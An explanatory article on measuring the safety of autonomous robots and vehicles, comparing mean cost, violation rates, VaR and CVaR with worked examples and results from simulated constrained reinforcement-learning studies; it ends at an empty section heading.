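# Average, frequency and worst-case safety metrics for autonomous systems, and whether one score is enough

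## What do the different kinds of safety number measure?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot or a drone. Developers and regulators describe its safety with numbers computed from records of its operation. Some of these numbers are averages, some are frequencies of bad events, and some describe only the worst occasions. Numbers computed from the same records can differ by a factor of ten or more.

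### A robot that must keep out of marked zones

Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels on a campus and must stay out of marked zones, such as a playground and a loading bay. Each delivery is a run, meaning one complete trial of the system. A violation is a breach of a stated safety limit during a run, which here means entering a marked zone. The robot logs its position once a second, and each second inside a zone adds 1 to the run cost, the total amount of violation in that run. A delivery that never enters a zone has a run cost of 0, and one that spends 100 seconds in the playground has a run cost of 100.

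Researchers who train robots in simulation use nearly the same arrangement. Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated tasks, contains "hazard" areas with no physical substance, and a robot incurs a penalty for entering them, as *AutoCost* (2023) describes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the cost of a run as

$$C = \sum_t c_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at time step $t$. Because no step has a negative cost, a long clean stretch never pays off an earlier violation.

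Severity is how bad an event is if it happens. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could happen, such as deliveries, miles or hours.

### What 100 deliveries look like in each measure

Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries, of which 90 cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each. Tetteh and Fleming use these figures to show what an average can hide. With $N$ runs and run costs $C_1, \dots, C_N$, the mean run cost is

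$$\bar C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i = \frac{10 \times 100}{100} = 10.$$

The fraction of runs with a violation is the number of runs with $C_i > 0$ divided by $N$, here 10%. The mean cost equals this fraction times the average cost of the runs with a violation, which measures their severity. Here that is 0.1 × 100 = 10. A robot with one delivery of cost 1,000 and 99 with no violation would have the same mean.

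An event rate is the number of events of a defined kind, $K$, divided by exposure, $E$. It cannot be calculated from the run costs alone. If each of the 10 bad deliveries included one entry into a zone and the 100 deliveries covered 50 miles, the rate would be 10/50, or 0.2 entries per mile. If the robot instead entered twenty times per bad delivery, for five seconds each time, every run cost would stay the same but the rate would be 4 entries per mile.

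The remaining measures concern the bad end of the distribution, which statisticians call the tail. The simplest is the maximum, the cost of the single worst run. Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the run cost that only a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceeds. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define it precisely as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{z : P[C > z] \le \alpha\}.$$

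Exactly 10% of the deliveries cost more than 0, so VaR at 0.1 is 0. At 0.05 it jumps to 100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average run cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u \, du.$$

With 100 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average of the ten largest costs, which is 100. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean cost of all the runs. As $\alpha$ shrinks, CVaR moves towards the maximum cost.

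Tetteh and Fleming set a budget of 25 per run, and the table applies it to each measure expressed in units of run cost.

| Measure | Value | Within a budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean run cost | 10 | yes |
| Runs with a violation | 10% | does not apply |
| Event rate (one entry per bad delivery) | 0.2 per mile | does not apply |
| Maximum run cost | 100 | no |
| VaR at 0.1 | 0 | yes |
| VaR at 0.05 | 100 | no |
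| CVaR at 0.5 | 20 | yes |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 100 | no |

The robot passes on its mean, but its worst tenth of deliveries averages four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming chose to hold the tail to a limit originally meant for the mean, which makes their test stricter than the usual one, though an individual run can still go over. The choice of level matters as much as the budget. For this robot, CVaR falls to exactly 25 at a level of 0.4, so an evaluator who averaged the worst half of runs would pass it.

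Published tail figures can be hard to compare because papers label the tail level differently. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, the finance paper behind much of the later work, name the level by the share of outcomes below the tail (0.90, 0.95 or 0.99). *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) does the same for vehicles. Tetteh and Fleming use the share of outcomes in the tail instead, so their 0.1 and the other papers' 0.9 both refer to the worst tenth of outcomes.

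The other trap is a shortcut. Rockafellar and Uryasev define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR, and they assume a smooth distribution in which no single loss value has a lump of probability. The delivery robot has a very large lump at zero. Its VaR at 0.1 is 0, every delivery costs at least 0, and the shortcut therefore returns the plain mean of 10 in place of 100. The integral above avoids the error. (VaR and CVaR also differ in their mathematical soundness and in how many runs they need.)

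Even a plain name like "violation rate" can refer to different measures. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, the "safety violation rate" is the share of task runs with at least one violation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), the "violation rate" is the share of time steps in violation. If each delivery lasts 1,000 seconds and the robot spends 100 seconds in violation on one delivery in ten, its violation rate is 10% by the survey's definition and 1% by the textbook's.

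### The choice of denominator

A robot's ten entries into marked zones could be reported as ten per 100 deliveries, ten per 50 miles or, if its routes took it past 200 marked zones, one per 20 zones passed. All three rates are correct, but they measure different things.

Road-safety researchers have argued for decades over what to divide crashes by. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reviewed some forty years of their definitions for its work on pedestrian and cyclist safety. FHWA's *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts* reports broad agreement in theory that exposure is the number of opportunities for a crash and that risk is crashes divided by exposure. In practice, researchers have divided by miles travelled, hours travelled, trips, streets crossed, resident population and even the square root of pedestrian volume times vehicle volume, mostly depending on what data they could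 get.

*Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure to the risk* (2015) proposes measuring exposure by counting hazardous situations, defined as events that bring road users close together or force one of them to act to stay on the road. Risk is then the proportion of these events that end in an accident. The paper adds that risk per event should normally fall as exposure rises, because people learn from repeated encounters. Dividing accidents by exposure would therefore not make a busy road and a quiet one fully comparable.

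*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robotics. It monitored robot arms in simulated kitchens and divided the number of violations by the number of "triggered events", the moments when a safety rule comes into force, such as the start of a grasp or the release of an object. Bad contact was the most common violation by raw count, but the rule against it came into force between 8.3 and 18.8 times per run, while the rule about releasing objects stably did so only about twice. Per triggered event, the two kinds of failure were about equally likely.

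Counting violations per run also favors a robot that does very little, since one that stalls at the depot never enters a playground. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave one robot controller a long list of written safety instructions. The share of runs with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. They therefore also report what share of a task's safety rules applied during each run, so that readers can tell a careful robot from an idle one.

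Counting per hazardous situation has the opposite weakness, because it gives no credit for avoiding hazards. Suppose two delivery robots each enter one in 20 of the zones they pass, but one plans routes past twice as many zones. It will enter twice as many, yet both robots will have the same per-zone rate. In the kitchen data, failed runs triggered more events than successful runs of similar complexity, as the robots retried, re-grasped and bumped into things. The robots caused some of that extra exposure themselves, and a per-situation rate does not reflect it. A rate per mile or per delivery is better when avoiding hazards is part of the job, and a rate per situation is better for measuring how well a system copes with the hazards it meets.

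### Duration and depth

A run cost is a sum over time, so it combines how long a violation lasts with how bad it is at each moment. Suppose a campus delivery adds 1 to its run cost for each second in a flower bed and 50 for each second in the playground. A delivery that spends 100 seconds in the flower bed and one that spends two seconds among children in the playground then both have a run cost of 100. The mean, the maximum and CVaR are all computed from run costs, so none of them can distinguish these two deliveries.

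One remedy is to report time separately. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, reports cumulative cost alongside "risk exposure time", the number of time steps a robot spends within a warning margin of a hazard. A similar count gives 100 for the flower-bed run and 2 for the playground run.

A yes-or-no count of violations loses more information, because it records neither how far a run exceeded the limit nor for how long. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm with a contact limit of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load. A push of 201 newtons and a blow of 500 newtons each count as one unsafe run. The paper's severity index measures how far the worst moment of a run exceeds the limit, on a scale that reaches its maximum of 1 at 400 newtons, so the push scores 0.005 and the blow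 scores 1.

This index has limitations too. A blow of 5,000 newtons would also score 1, and so would a 500-newton press lasting ten seconds. Averaged over all runs, including safe ones, the index equals the chance of an unsafe run times the average severity of unsafe runs, the same product that gave the delivery robot its mean of 10. Fan and colleagues therefore report the severity of unsafe runs separately.

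### Single scores, panels and their purposes

A single score is one number that people use to rank, accept or reject systems. A panel shows several safety metrics side by side without merging them. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a single score. It combines two components, which account for the collision relevance of objects and the time needed for perception, using adjustable weights that add up to 1. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and the paper labels scores up to 0.2 as a high risk of fatality. It says a single number makes systems easy to compare.

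Fan and colleagues chose four metrics: the share of tasks completed, the share of runs without a violation, the share of runs that succeeded unsafely, and the severity index. Of the 18 controllers they tested on tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-7B had the lowest share of unsafe successes, 10.8%, but the third-worst severity. Many of its unsafe runs failed the task, so they did not count as unsafe successes.

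An evaluation can use both a panel of metrics and a single score. Lyu and colleagues base their analysis on a panel and add a summary score for compact comparison. Bista's textbook lists mean cost, violation rate, maximum violation and CVaR as separate metrics to report. To choose which saved version of a controller to keep, it uses a weighted formula that subtracts penalties for excess cost and for violations from the reward. A panel alone doesn't settle that choice when different versions do best on different metrics.

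Systems can be ranked without a threshold, as long as they are all measured in the same way. Deciding whether to accept a system requires a threshold and a view on how much the worst runs should count. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with a fictional Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit large enough to cover the harm a robot may do. If the delivery robot's costs were in dollars, an agency that based the deposit on the average would ask for $10 per delivery, and one that based it on the worst case would ask for $100. Planning only for the worst case can make a robot too cautious to be useful, and they remark that a car whose only goal is never to crash would stay in the garage.

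Monitoring requires less information. A regulator who wants to notice trouble early can use raw incident reports, such as the crash reports that US driverless-car companies must file with the federal road-safety agency. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such reports work well for monitoring but are a poor basis for ranking companies. A larger fleet has more chances to crash, and the reports do not include the mileage needed to correct for this.

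Finding faults requires detail about the kinds of failure, but sometimes doesn't require a denominator such as miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that mileage is available for only a few driverless-car operators, so it compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, given that a crash has occurred. This comparison can include every company that files reports and can point engineers to the situations their cars handle differently from people. It cannot show whether the cars crash more or less often.

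## How can safety numbers agree overall and disagree about the worst runs?

Two safety metrics can rank a long list of systems in nearly the same order but differ on which of the best two is safer.

### Frequency times severity

The mean run cost is, as before, the fraction $p$ of runs with a violation times the average cost $s$ of those runs:

$$\bar C = p \times s.$$

Robots with the same mean cost of 10 as the campus robot can therefore behave very differently. A robot could have that mean because of a nuisance with a cost of 20 on every second delivery, or because of a disaster with a cost of 1,000 on one delivery in a hundred.

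In the robot-arm tests by Fan and colleagues, the controllers GR00T-N1.7 and OpenVLA-7B had almost the same severity index averaged over all tabletop runs, 0.169 and 0.174. The averages are close because GR00T-N1.7 broke a safety limit more often, in 28.0% of its runs compared with 22.6%, but OpenVLA-7B's unsafe runs were more severe on average. Dividing the average index by the frequency gives a severity of about 0.60 per unsafe run for GR00T-N1.7 and 0.77 for OpenVLA-7B. For the 200-newton contact limit, those values correspond to forces of roughly 320 and 354 newtons.

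Frequency and severity can also reveal different weak spots within one system. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines AI driving models under artificial disturbances of increasing strength. The models stayed within a set error budget up to a disturbance level of 50 in lane keeping and 70 at stop signals. But 2.9% of the lane-keeping failures were highly severe, compared with 11.8% of the stop-signal failures. A disturbed model drifts a little within its lane, but at a stop signal it may drive on instead of stopping. An engineer who looked only at how easily the models fail would work on lane keeping first.

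### How far the tail can exceed the mean

The mean does put limits on the tail. Because no run cost is negative,

$$\bar C \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \frac{\bar C}{\alpha}.$$

With 100 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average of the ten most expensive runs. Those ten must average at least as much as all 100 together, which gives the left-hand side. Their total also cannot exceed the total of all 100, since the other 90 runs cost zero or more. Ten times CVaR is therefore at most 100 times the mean, which gives the right-hand side. The same step in terms of the integral that defines CVaR is

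$$\alpha \, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u \, du \;\le\; \int_0^{1} \mathrm{VaR}_u \, du = \bar C.$$

The upper limit also follows from the fact that CVaR is the minimum, over all thresholds $\theta$, of $\theta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\theta, 0)]$. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes in a proof that, for any non-negative loss, this expression equals $\bar C/\alpha$ at $\theta = 0$. CVaR therefore cannot exceed $\bar C/\alpha$.

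CVaR equals the mean when every run has the same cost. It reaches its upper limit, $1/\alpha$ times the mean, when all the cost lies in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. This is the case for the campus robot, whose CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is exactly ten times its mean. The limit is twenty times the mean at $\alpha = 0.05$ and twice the mean at $\alpha = 0.5$.

The ceiling helps check published figures. Tetteh and Fleming list one trained controller with a mean cost of 20, a CVaR at 0.1 of 204 and a ratio of 10.2, which is above the ceiling of 10. Rounding probably explains the excess, because a true mean of 20.4 would round to 20 and give a ratio of exactly 10.

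An evaluator can also use these limits to decide when to skip the tail measurement. Under a budget of 25, a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees that CVaR at 0.1 is within budget, and a mean above 25 guarantees that it is over. If the mean is between 2.5 and 25, the evaluator has to measure the tail to find out. For the worst 1% of runs, that range widens to between 0.25 and 25.

The mean and CVaR can rank systems in opposite orders only if some violations are more severe than others. If every violation, by any system, has the same severity $s$, then CVaR is the smaller of $s$ and $\bar C/\alpha$, where $\bar C$ is the mean over all runs. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves this for errors that count as 0 or 1, and multiplying by $s$ gives the general form. A system with a higher mean therefore can't have a lower CVaR, although systems that violate in more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs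 all tie at $s$.

In the second case, both systems violate in no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of their runs. All their cost then falls inside the tail, so each system's CVaR is its mean cost $\bar C$ divided by $\alpha$, and ranking by CVaR repeats the ranking by mean. The robot with ten bad deliveries at 100 and the robot with one at 1,000 both have a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 100 at level 0.1. Lowering the level to 0.01 separates them, with CVaRs of 100 and 1,000 respectively. For cars that crash once in a million trips, CVaR at 0.1 is ten times the mean.

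### Five systems and one exchange

The table shows five invented systems with 100 runs each. Within a system, every run with a violation costs the same.

| System | Runs with a violation | Cost of each | Mean run cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Rank by mean | Rank by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 150 | 1.5 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 200 | 120 | 200 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 80 | 300 | 240 | 300 | 4 | 4 |
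| E | 90 | 400 | 360 | 400 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. With $n$ systems, and with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of system $i$, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(1+1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

The ordinary correlation between the two columns of values is even higher, at about 0.99. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the mean is an adequate substitute for the tail.

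But nobody would deploy C, D or E, which violate a limit in at least 60% of runs. The choice is between A and B, the only pair on which the measures disagree. B does less harm in total, 150 per hundred runs against 200 for A, but A never has a run worse than 10. Which is better depends on whether the operator can accept an occasional run of 150 from B, and a correlation coefficient doesn't help decide that.

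Most of the agreement follows from the large gaps between the systems' means. If one system's mean is more than ten times another's, its CVaR at 0.1 must also be higher, because the better system's CVaR is at most ten times its own mean. C, D and E each have a mean at least 60 times that of A or B, so the two measures must agree on six of the ten pairs. Adding five more very poor systems, ranked in the same order by both measures, would raise the rank correlation to 0.99 without changing A or B. Removing C, D and E instead would lower it to −1.

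### Why a wide range produces a high correlation

Medical statisticians have warned about this effect for decades. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people chosen to cover a wide range, the two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. If correlation measured agreement, the meters would agree less well within each half of the group than across the whole group, which Bland and Altman called absurd. The differences between paired readings showed that one meter might read 80 litres per minute below the other or 76 above, too much for clinical use.

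In *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, Bland and Altman (2011) later explained the drop. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. If the people (or robots) in a sample are much alike, there is little variation to account for. Bland and Altman also caution that a weak correlation in a narrow group does not prove that the two quantities are unrelated. If mean and CVaR correlate poorly among a handful of good robots, the mean may still carry information about the tail, but too little to separate those robots.

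A single very bad system can create most of a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) compares automatic scores for machine translation with human ratings. One score had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings of 22 English-to-German systems, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. The score correctly identified one terrible system but was useless for telling the others apart.

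Mathur and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with small groups of top systems. Earlier work had found that the correlation between scores and human ratings often vanished among the best four systems, which suggested that the scores fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation for each group of four consecutively ranked systems and found that it varied widely across the whole quality range. In German-to-English, two scores correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four. With so few systems, and such small gaps between them, chance could explain either result.

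A system's rank can change between measures by chance or because the measures really conflict, and the rankings alone may not show which. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranks 12 language models on a benchmark and again on real changes in companies, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, but the models ranked fourth to eighth there had nearly identical scores, so more data might well move it back. By contrast, if the table gives the true cost distributions of A and B, they will swap places between measures however many runs an evaluator adds.

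Reports should preferably show agreement separately for pairs of systems that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises the usual correlation for rewarding a metric that ranks "easy" pairs, whose quality plainly differs. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) grouped pairs of language models by the difference in their scores on a full test, then checked how often a shortened test ranked each pair in the same order. For models two percentage points apart, no method of choosing ten questions gave the right order more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, many methods passed 90%. Yauney and colleagues summarise each short test by the smallest gap at which it ranks pairs correctly at least 80% of the time.

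The same layout would suit mean cost and CVaR. An evaluator could list how often the two measures agree for pairs whose means are within 10% of each other, within a factor of two, and more than a factor of ten apart. At a CVaR level of 0.1, the measures will always agree for the last group, so that agreement is not evidence that they are interchangeable.

Some safety metrics don't agree well even overall. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied 51 variants of 33 vehicle metrics to records of ordinary highway driving and of crashes and near misses. Over all pairs of metrics, an agreement index from 0 to 1 averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A developer who relied on one of these metrics could not assume that the others would give similar results.

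### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Researchers usually test each controller on several tasks. Hard tasks raise both the mean and the tail for every controller, so differences in task difficulty alone can make the two correlate when the results from all tasks are pooled.

An extreme case shows how strong this is. Imagine three controllers on eight tasks, where every controller does worse on each harder task by both measures. On each task, the order by mean is the exact reverse of the order by CVaR. The best and worst controllers then differ by two ranks each and the middle one stays put, so each task adds 8 to the sum of squared rank differences. Over all 24 results,

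$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{24 \times 575} \approx 0.97,$$

even though the correlation within every single task is −1.

The main results of Tetteh and Fleming cover three training methods on eight simulated tasks. Across the 24 combinations, the rank correlation between mean cost and CVaR at 0.1 works out to about 0.90. On four of the eight tasks, both measures rank the three methods in the same order. On PointGoal2, a navigation task, the order is fully reversed, with mean costs of 55, 58 and 90 and corresponding CVaRs of 475, 358 and 297. This reversal alone is weak evidence, since two of the means are almost tied and each figure averages only three training runs, but it is enough to show that the overall correlation is little help in choosing a method for PointGoal2.

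Fan and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing task success with safety using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Over all tasks the correlation was 0.53, which means about 77% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. But 78% of the pairs compared results from different groups of tasks, and the kitchen tasks had much lower success and safety than the tabletop ones. Within groups, the correlation fell to 0.34, or about 67% of pairs in the same order. The controller with the highest success rate was also the safest in only two of the five groups. Some of the fall in correlation would occur with any narrower range of results, but someone choosing a controller for a kitchen is choosing within that narrower range.

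Pooling can distort a correlation in either direction. In *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, a study of gene measurements, simulated groups had no correlation within them, but shifting the averages of two groups could move the pooled correlation anywhere from −0.56 to 0.48. Statisticians call the general problem Simpson's paradox, and *Context-dependent correlations mislead transcriptomic network inference in bulk and single-cell data* points out that a pooled correlation can contradict the correlation in every group.

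A correlation pooled across tasks is useful for checking whether two measures identify the same tasks as dangerous, but choosing between controllers requires a separate correlation for each task.

### When cost distributions cross

The metrics conflict over A and B because the two have differently shaped cost distributions. For each cost $x$, an evaluator can plot the share of runs that cost more than $x$. A's curve stays at 20% until $x$ reaches 10, then drops to zero. B's curve stays at 1% until $x$ reaches 150. The curves cross at 10, so A is more likely than B to have some violation but less likely to have a serious one.

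If one system's curve never rises above the other's, a condition called stochastic dominance, the mean and CVaR at every level agree on which system is safer, apart from ties. If the curves cross, these metrics may disagree. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), a paper on evaluating robots that learn by imitation, therefore uses a partial ordering, which ranks neither robot above the other when their curves cross.

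Both measures are areas under these curves. The mean is the whole area, $0.20 \times 10 = 2$ for A and $0.01 \times 150 = 1.5$ for B. For CVaR, the evaluator first cuts off everything above the height $\alpha$ and then divides the remaining area by $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\infty} \min\big(P[C > x],\, \alpha\big)\, dx.$$

At a level of 0.1, the cut removes the top half of A's block because many of A's violations fall outside the worst tenth of runs. This leaves an area of 1, which gives a CVaR of 10. B's long strip is 0.01 high, so the cut does not touch it, and its area of 1.5 gives a CVaR of 15.

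Moving the cut changes the winner.

| Level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7.5 | B |
| 0.15 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15 | A |
| 0.05 | 10 | 30 | A |
| 0.01 | 10 | 150 | A |

So the ranking of A and B also depends on what share of the worst runs the tail measure averages. An evaluator who averages the worst fifth of runs will choose B, and one who averages the worst tenth will choose A.

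Crossing curves make a conflict possible but not certain. If B's one bad run had a cost of 250 instead of 150, B's mean would be 2.5. The curves would still cross, and A would still violate a limit twenty times as often, but A would have the lower CVaR at every level. Mathematicians call this weaker kind of agreement the increasing convex order, which *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) describes as holding exactly when expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, has the same order at every level. For A and B, the break-even point is a bad run of 200. Below that, which system has the lower CVaR depends on the level. At 200 or above, B does better only on the count of violations.

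An evaluator can sometimes tell from two summary figures that two curves cross. Tetteh and Fleming trained a controller on the same navigation task with different numbers of hazards. With one hazard, 90% of runs stayed within the budget of 25 and CVaR at 0.1 was 40.9. With two hazards, 94% stayed within budget, but CVaR was 116.2. Adding the second hazard meant that fewer runs exceeded the budget and the average over the worst tenth was nearly three times as high, so the curves must cross somewhere above 25. The share of safe runs alone would have made the two-hazard result look like an improvement, even though that controller barely did its task, with a slightly negative average reward against 27.9 for the other. Each setting had only one training run.

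## How often do trained controllers pass on average and fail in their worst runs?

Researchers who train robots under a safety budget usually report the mean run cost and little else. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming, whose one-hazard and two-hazard controllers appeared above, published a study that measured the worst runs of the standard training methods under one protocol. They found no earlier study that had done this.

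The simulated robots learned by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and gradually favors those that earn the most reward. Researchers call the total reward in a run its return. The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box among hazards, and every time step in violation counts against a safety budget. In its locomotion tasks, a simulated body with legs has to run, and each step above a speed limit uses 1 unit of the budget. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps, so with a budget of 25, a running robot may speed for 2.5% of a full-length run.

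Tetteh and Fleming tested each trained controller in 100 runs and recorded its return, mean cost and CVaR at 0.1. They call a controller tail-safe if that CVaR is within the budget.

### Why a limit on the average leaves the worst runs free

The standard methods look for the controller $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J_R$ whose expected cost $J_C$ stays within a budget $d$. Many of them do this by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost:

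$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training raises the weight on safety while the mean safety cost is above the budget and lowers it while the mean is below. Suppose one controller has a safety cost of 30 on every run, and another has a cost of 300 on one run in ten and zero on the rest. Both have a mean of 30, which is 5 over the budget of 25, so the weight rises equally for both. The campus robot from the first section has a mean of only 10, so training would put less weight on safety, even though a tenth of its deliveries have a cost of 100 each.

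The penalty is also the same for every unit of cost, so cutting 10 units from a run that costs 300 counts the same as cutting 10 from a run that costs 30. Training therefore removes the cost that it can remove with the least reward lost, and that may not be in the worst runs.

### Navigation: every tail fails, and most means fail too

Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks, though not in every combination. In all nine results, the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. They later compared three methods on four navigation tasks, and again no method was tail-safe. The table shows selected results from both comparisons.

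| Task | Training method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian (one training run) | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

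In the navigation tasks, controllers failed on both measures more often than they passed on average and failed in the tail, the pattern in the paper's title. In the first comparison, only CPO on PointGoal1 met the mean budget, and the second comparison added only the two PointPush1 results in the table. All three failed in the tail, so passing on average was no evidence of passing in the tail.

Those three controllers also made little progress on their tasks. CPO earned a return of 2.9, while other methods earned about 25, and both PointPush1 controllers earned roughly nothing. OQ-SAC's CVaR on PointPush1 is at the ceiling of ten times its mean cost, so nine tenths of its runs had almost no violations, but the robot achieved almost nothing in them. A developer who looked only at the mean cost of 20 would see a pass and miss both the high costs in the worst runs and the poor task performance.

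### Four stricter kinds of constraint

The standard methods may fail in their worst runs because they were not designed to limit how bad those runs get. Tetteh and Fleming therefore tried four families of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

One family of methods learned to predict whether a violation lay ahead. In its gated version, the robot pursued reward when the prediction was favorable and otherwise avoided danger. Another family showed the robot how much of its budget was left in the current run and replaced its reward with a penalty once it exceeded the budget. A third kept the multiplier $\lambda$ but set it from the worst of the ten latest training runs. With CVaR at 0.1, the worst tenth of ten runs is a single run, so $\lambda$ was based on a noisy signal. The last family predicted a distribution of future costs for each action and penalized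 its upper end.

All four failed in the same way. As the constraint tightened, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 PointGoal1 settings with full test results, including one unconstrained reference, was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the two families with replications had almost no return and tails 8 to 17 times the budget at every level of strictness.

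Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to do its task, so a penalty cannot separate useful moves from dangerous ones. That would explain the lost return. It is less clear why a robot that has stopped earning reward still accumulates costs in the hundreds. It may be getting stuck in or beside a hazard, though Tetteh and Fleming did not test this. That would fit their plots of cost over time for a different method, in which the highest-cost navigation runs collected violations over long stretches.

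### Why running robots did better

Results were much better on the locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, explores optimistically and penalizes the average of the worst quarter of the costs it predicts for an action. It was tail-safe in every training run for three of the four simulated bodies. For the fourth, Walker2d, it was tail-safe in four of five training runs and narrowly failed in the other, with a CVaR of 28.3.

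The penalty on predicted bad outcomes does not seem to explain the tail safety, because a variant that penalized the average predicted cost was also tail-safe in every training run on the two bodies where it was tested. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on the same two bodies, in a single training run on each, when it was trained to a mean of 10 or 5 but tested against 25. By contrast, WCSAC, which estimates the tail from a bell curve, had a CVaR of about 180 on the Hopper body.

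The ceiling from the previous section explains much of this. OQ-SAC's mean costs on the four bodies were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4, too low to allow a very bad tail. Every navigation result had a mean cost of at least 8.

Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail can be controlled when a controller reliably produces runs that are both safe and high in return. In a separate check, all 200 of OQ-SAC's runs on HalfCheetah were safe, as were 99.5% on Walker2d, and returns were high on both. On PointButton1, only 7% of runs were both safe and high in return.

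Part of this explanation is true by definition. If ten or more runs in a hundred exceed the budget, the ten worst runs must average more than the budget, so a controller can be tail-safe only if over 90% of its runs are safe. The one-hazard controller, with 90% safe runs, therefore could not be tail-safe, despite its high return. The informative part of the explanation is the claim about return, that the safe runs in navigation were mostly ones in which the robot did little.

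The study can't show what makes a task controllable. The tasks with controllable tails were all locomotion tasks and the rest were all navigation tasks, so any difference between the two kinds could be responsible. For instance, a running robot breaks the rule only through its own speed, while a navigating robot meets a new layout of hazards in each run. Varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1 was meant to help identify the cause. CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 82 with four and 177 with eight, while return stayed nearly constant. With sixteen hazards, CVaR reached 397 and return collapsed. But no setting was safe, the two-hazard result broke the pattern, and each setting had only one training run.

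The estimates are also rough. Each CVaR is based on ten runs, and most results average three training runs that differ widely. The 204 on PointPush1, for example, has a standard deviation of 139. Averaging over training runs can hide failures just as averaging over test runs does, which matters because a customer would receive only one of the trained controllers. On Hopper, the PPO-Lagrangian method's average CVaR of 18 was within budget, but at least one of its three trained controllers exceeded it.

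### Robot arms that finish the task unsafely

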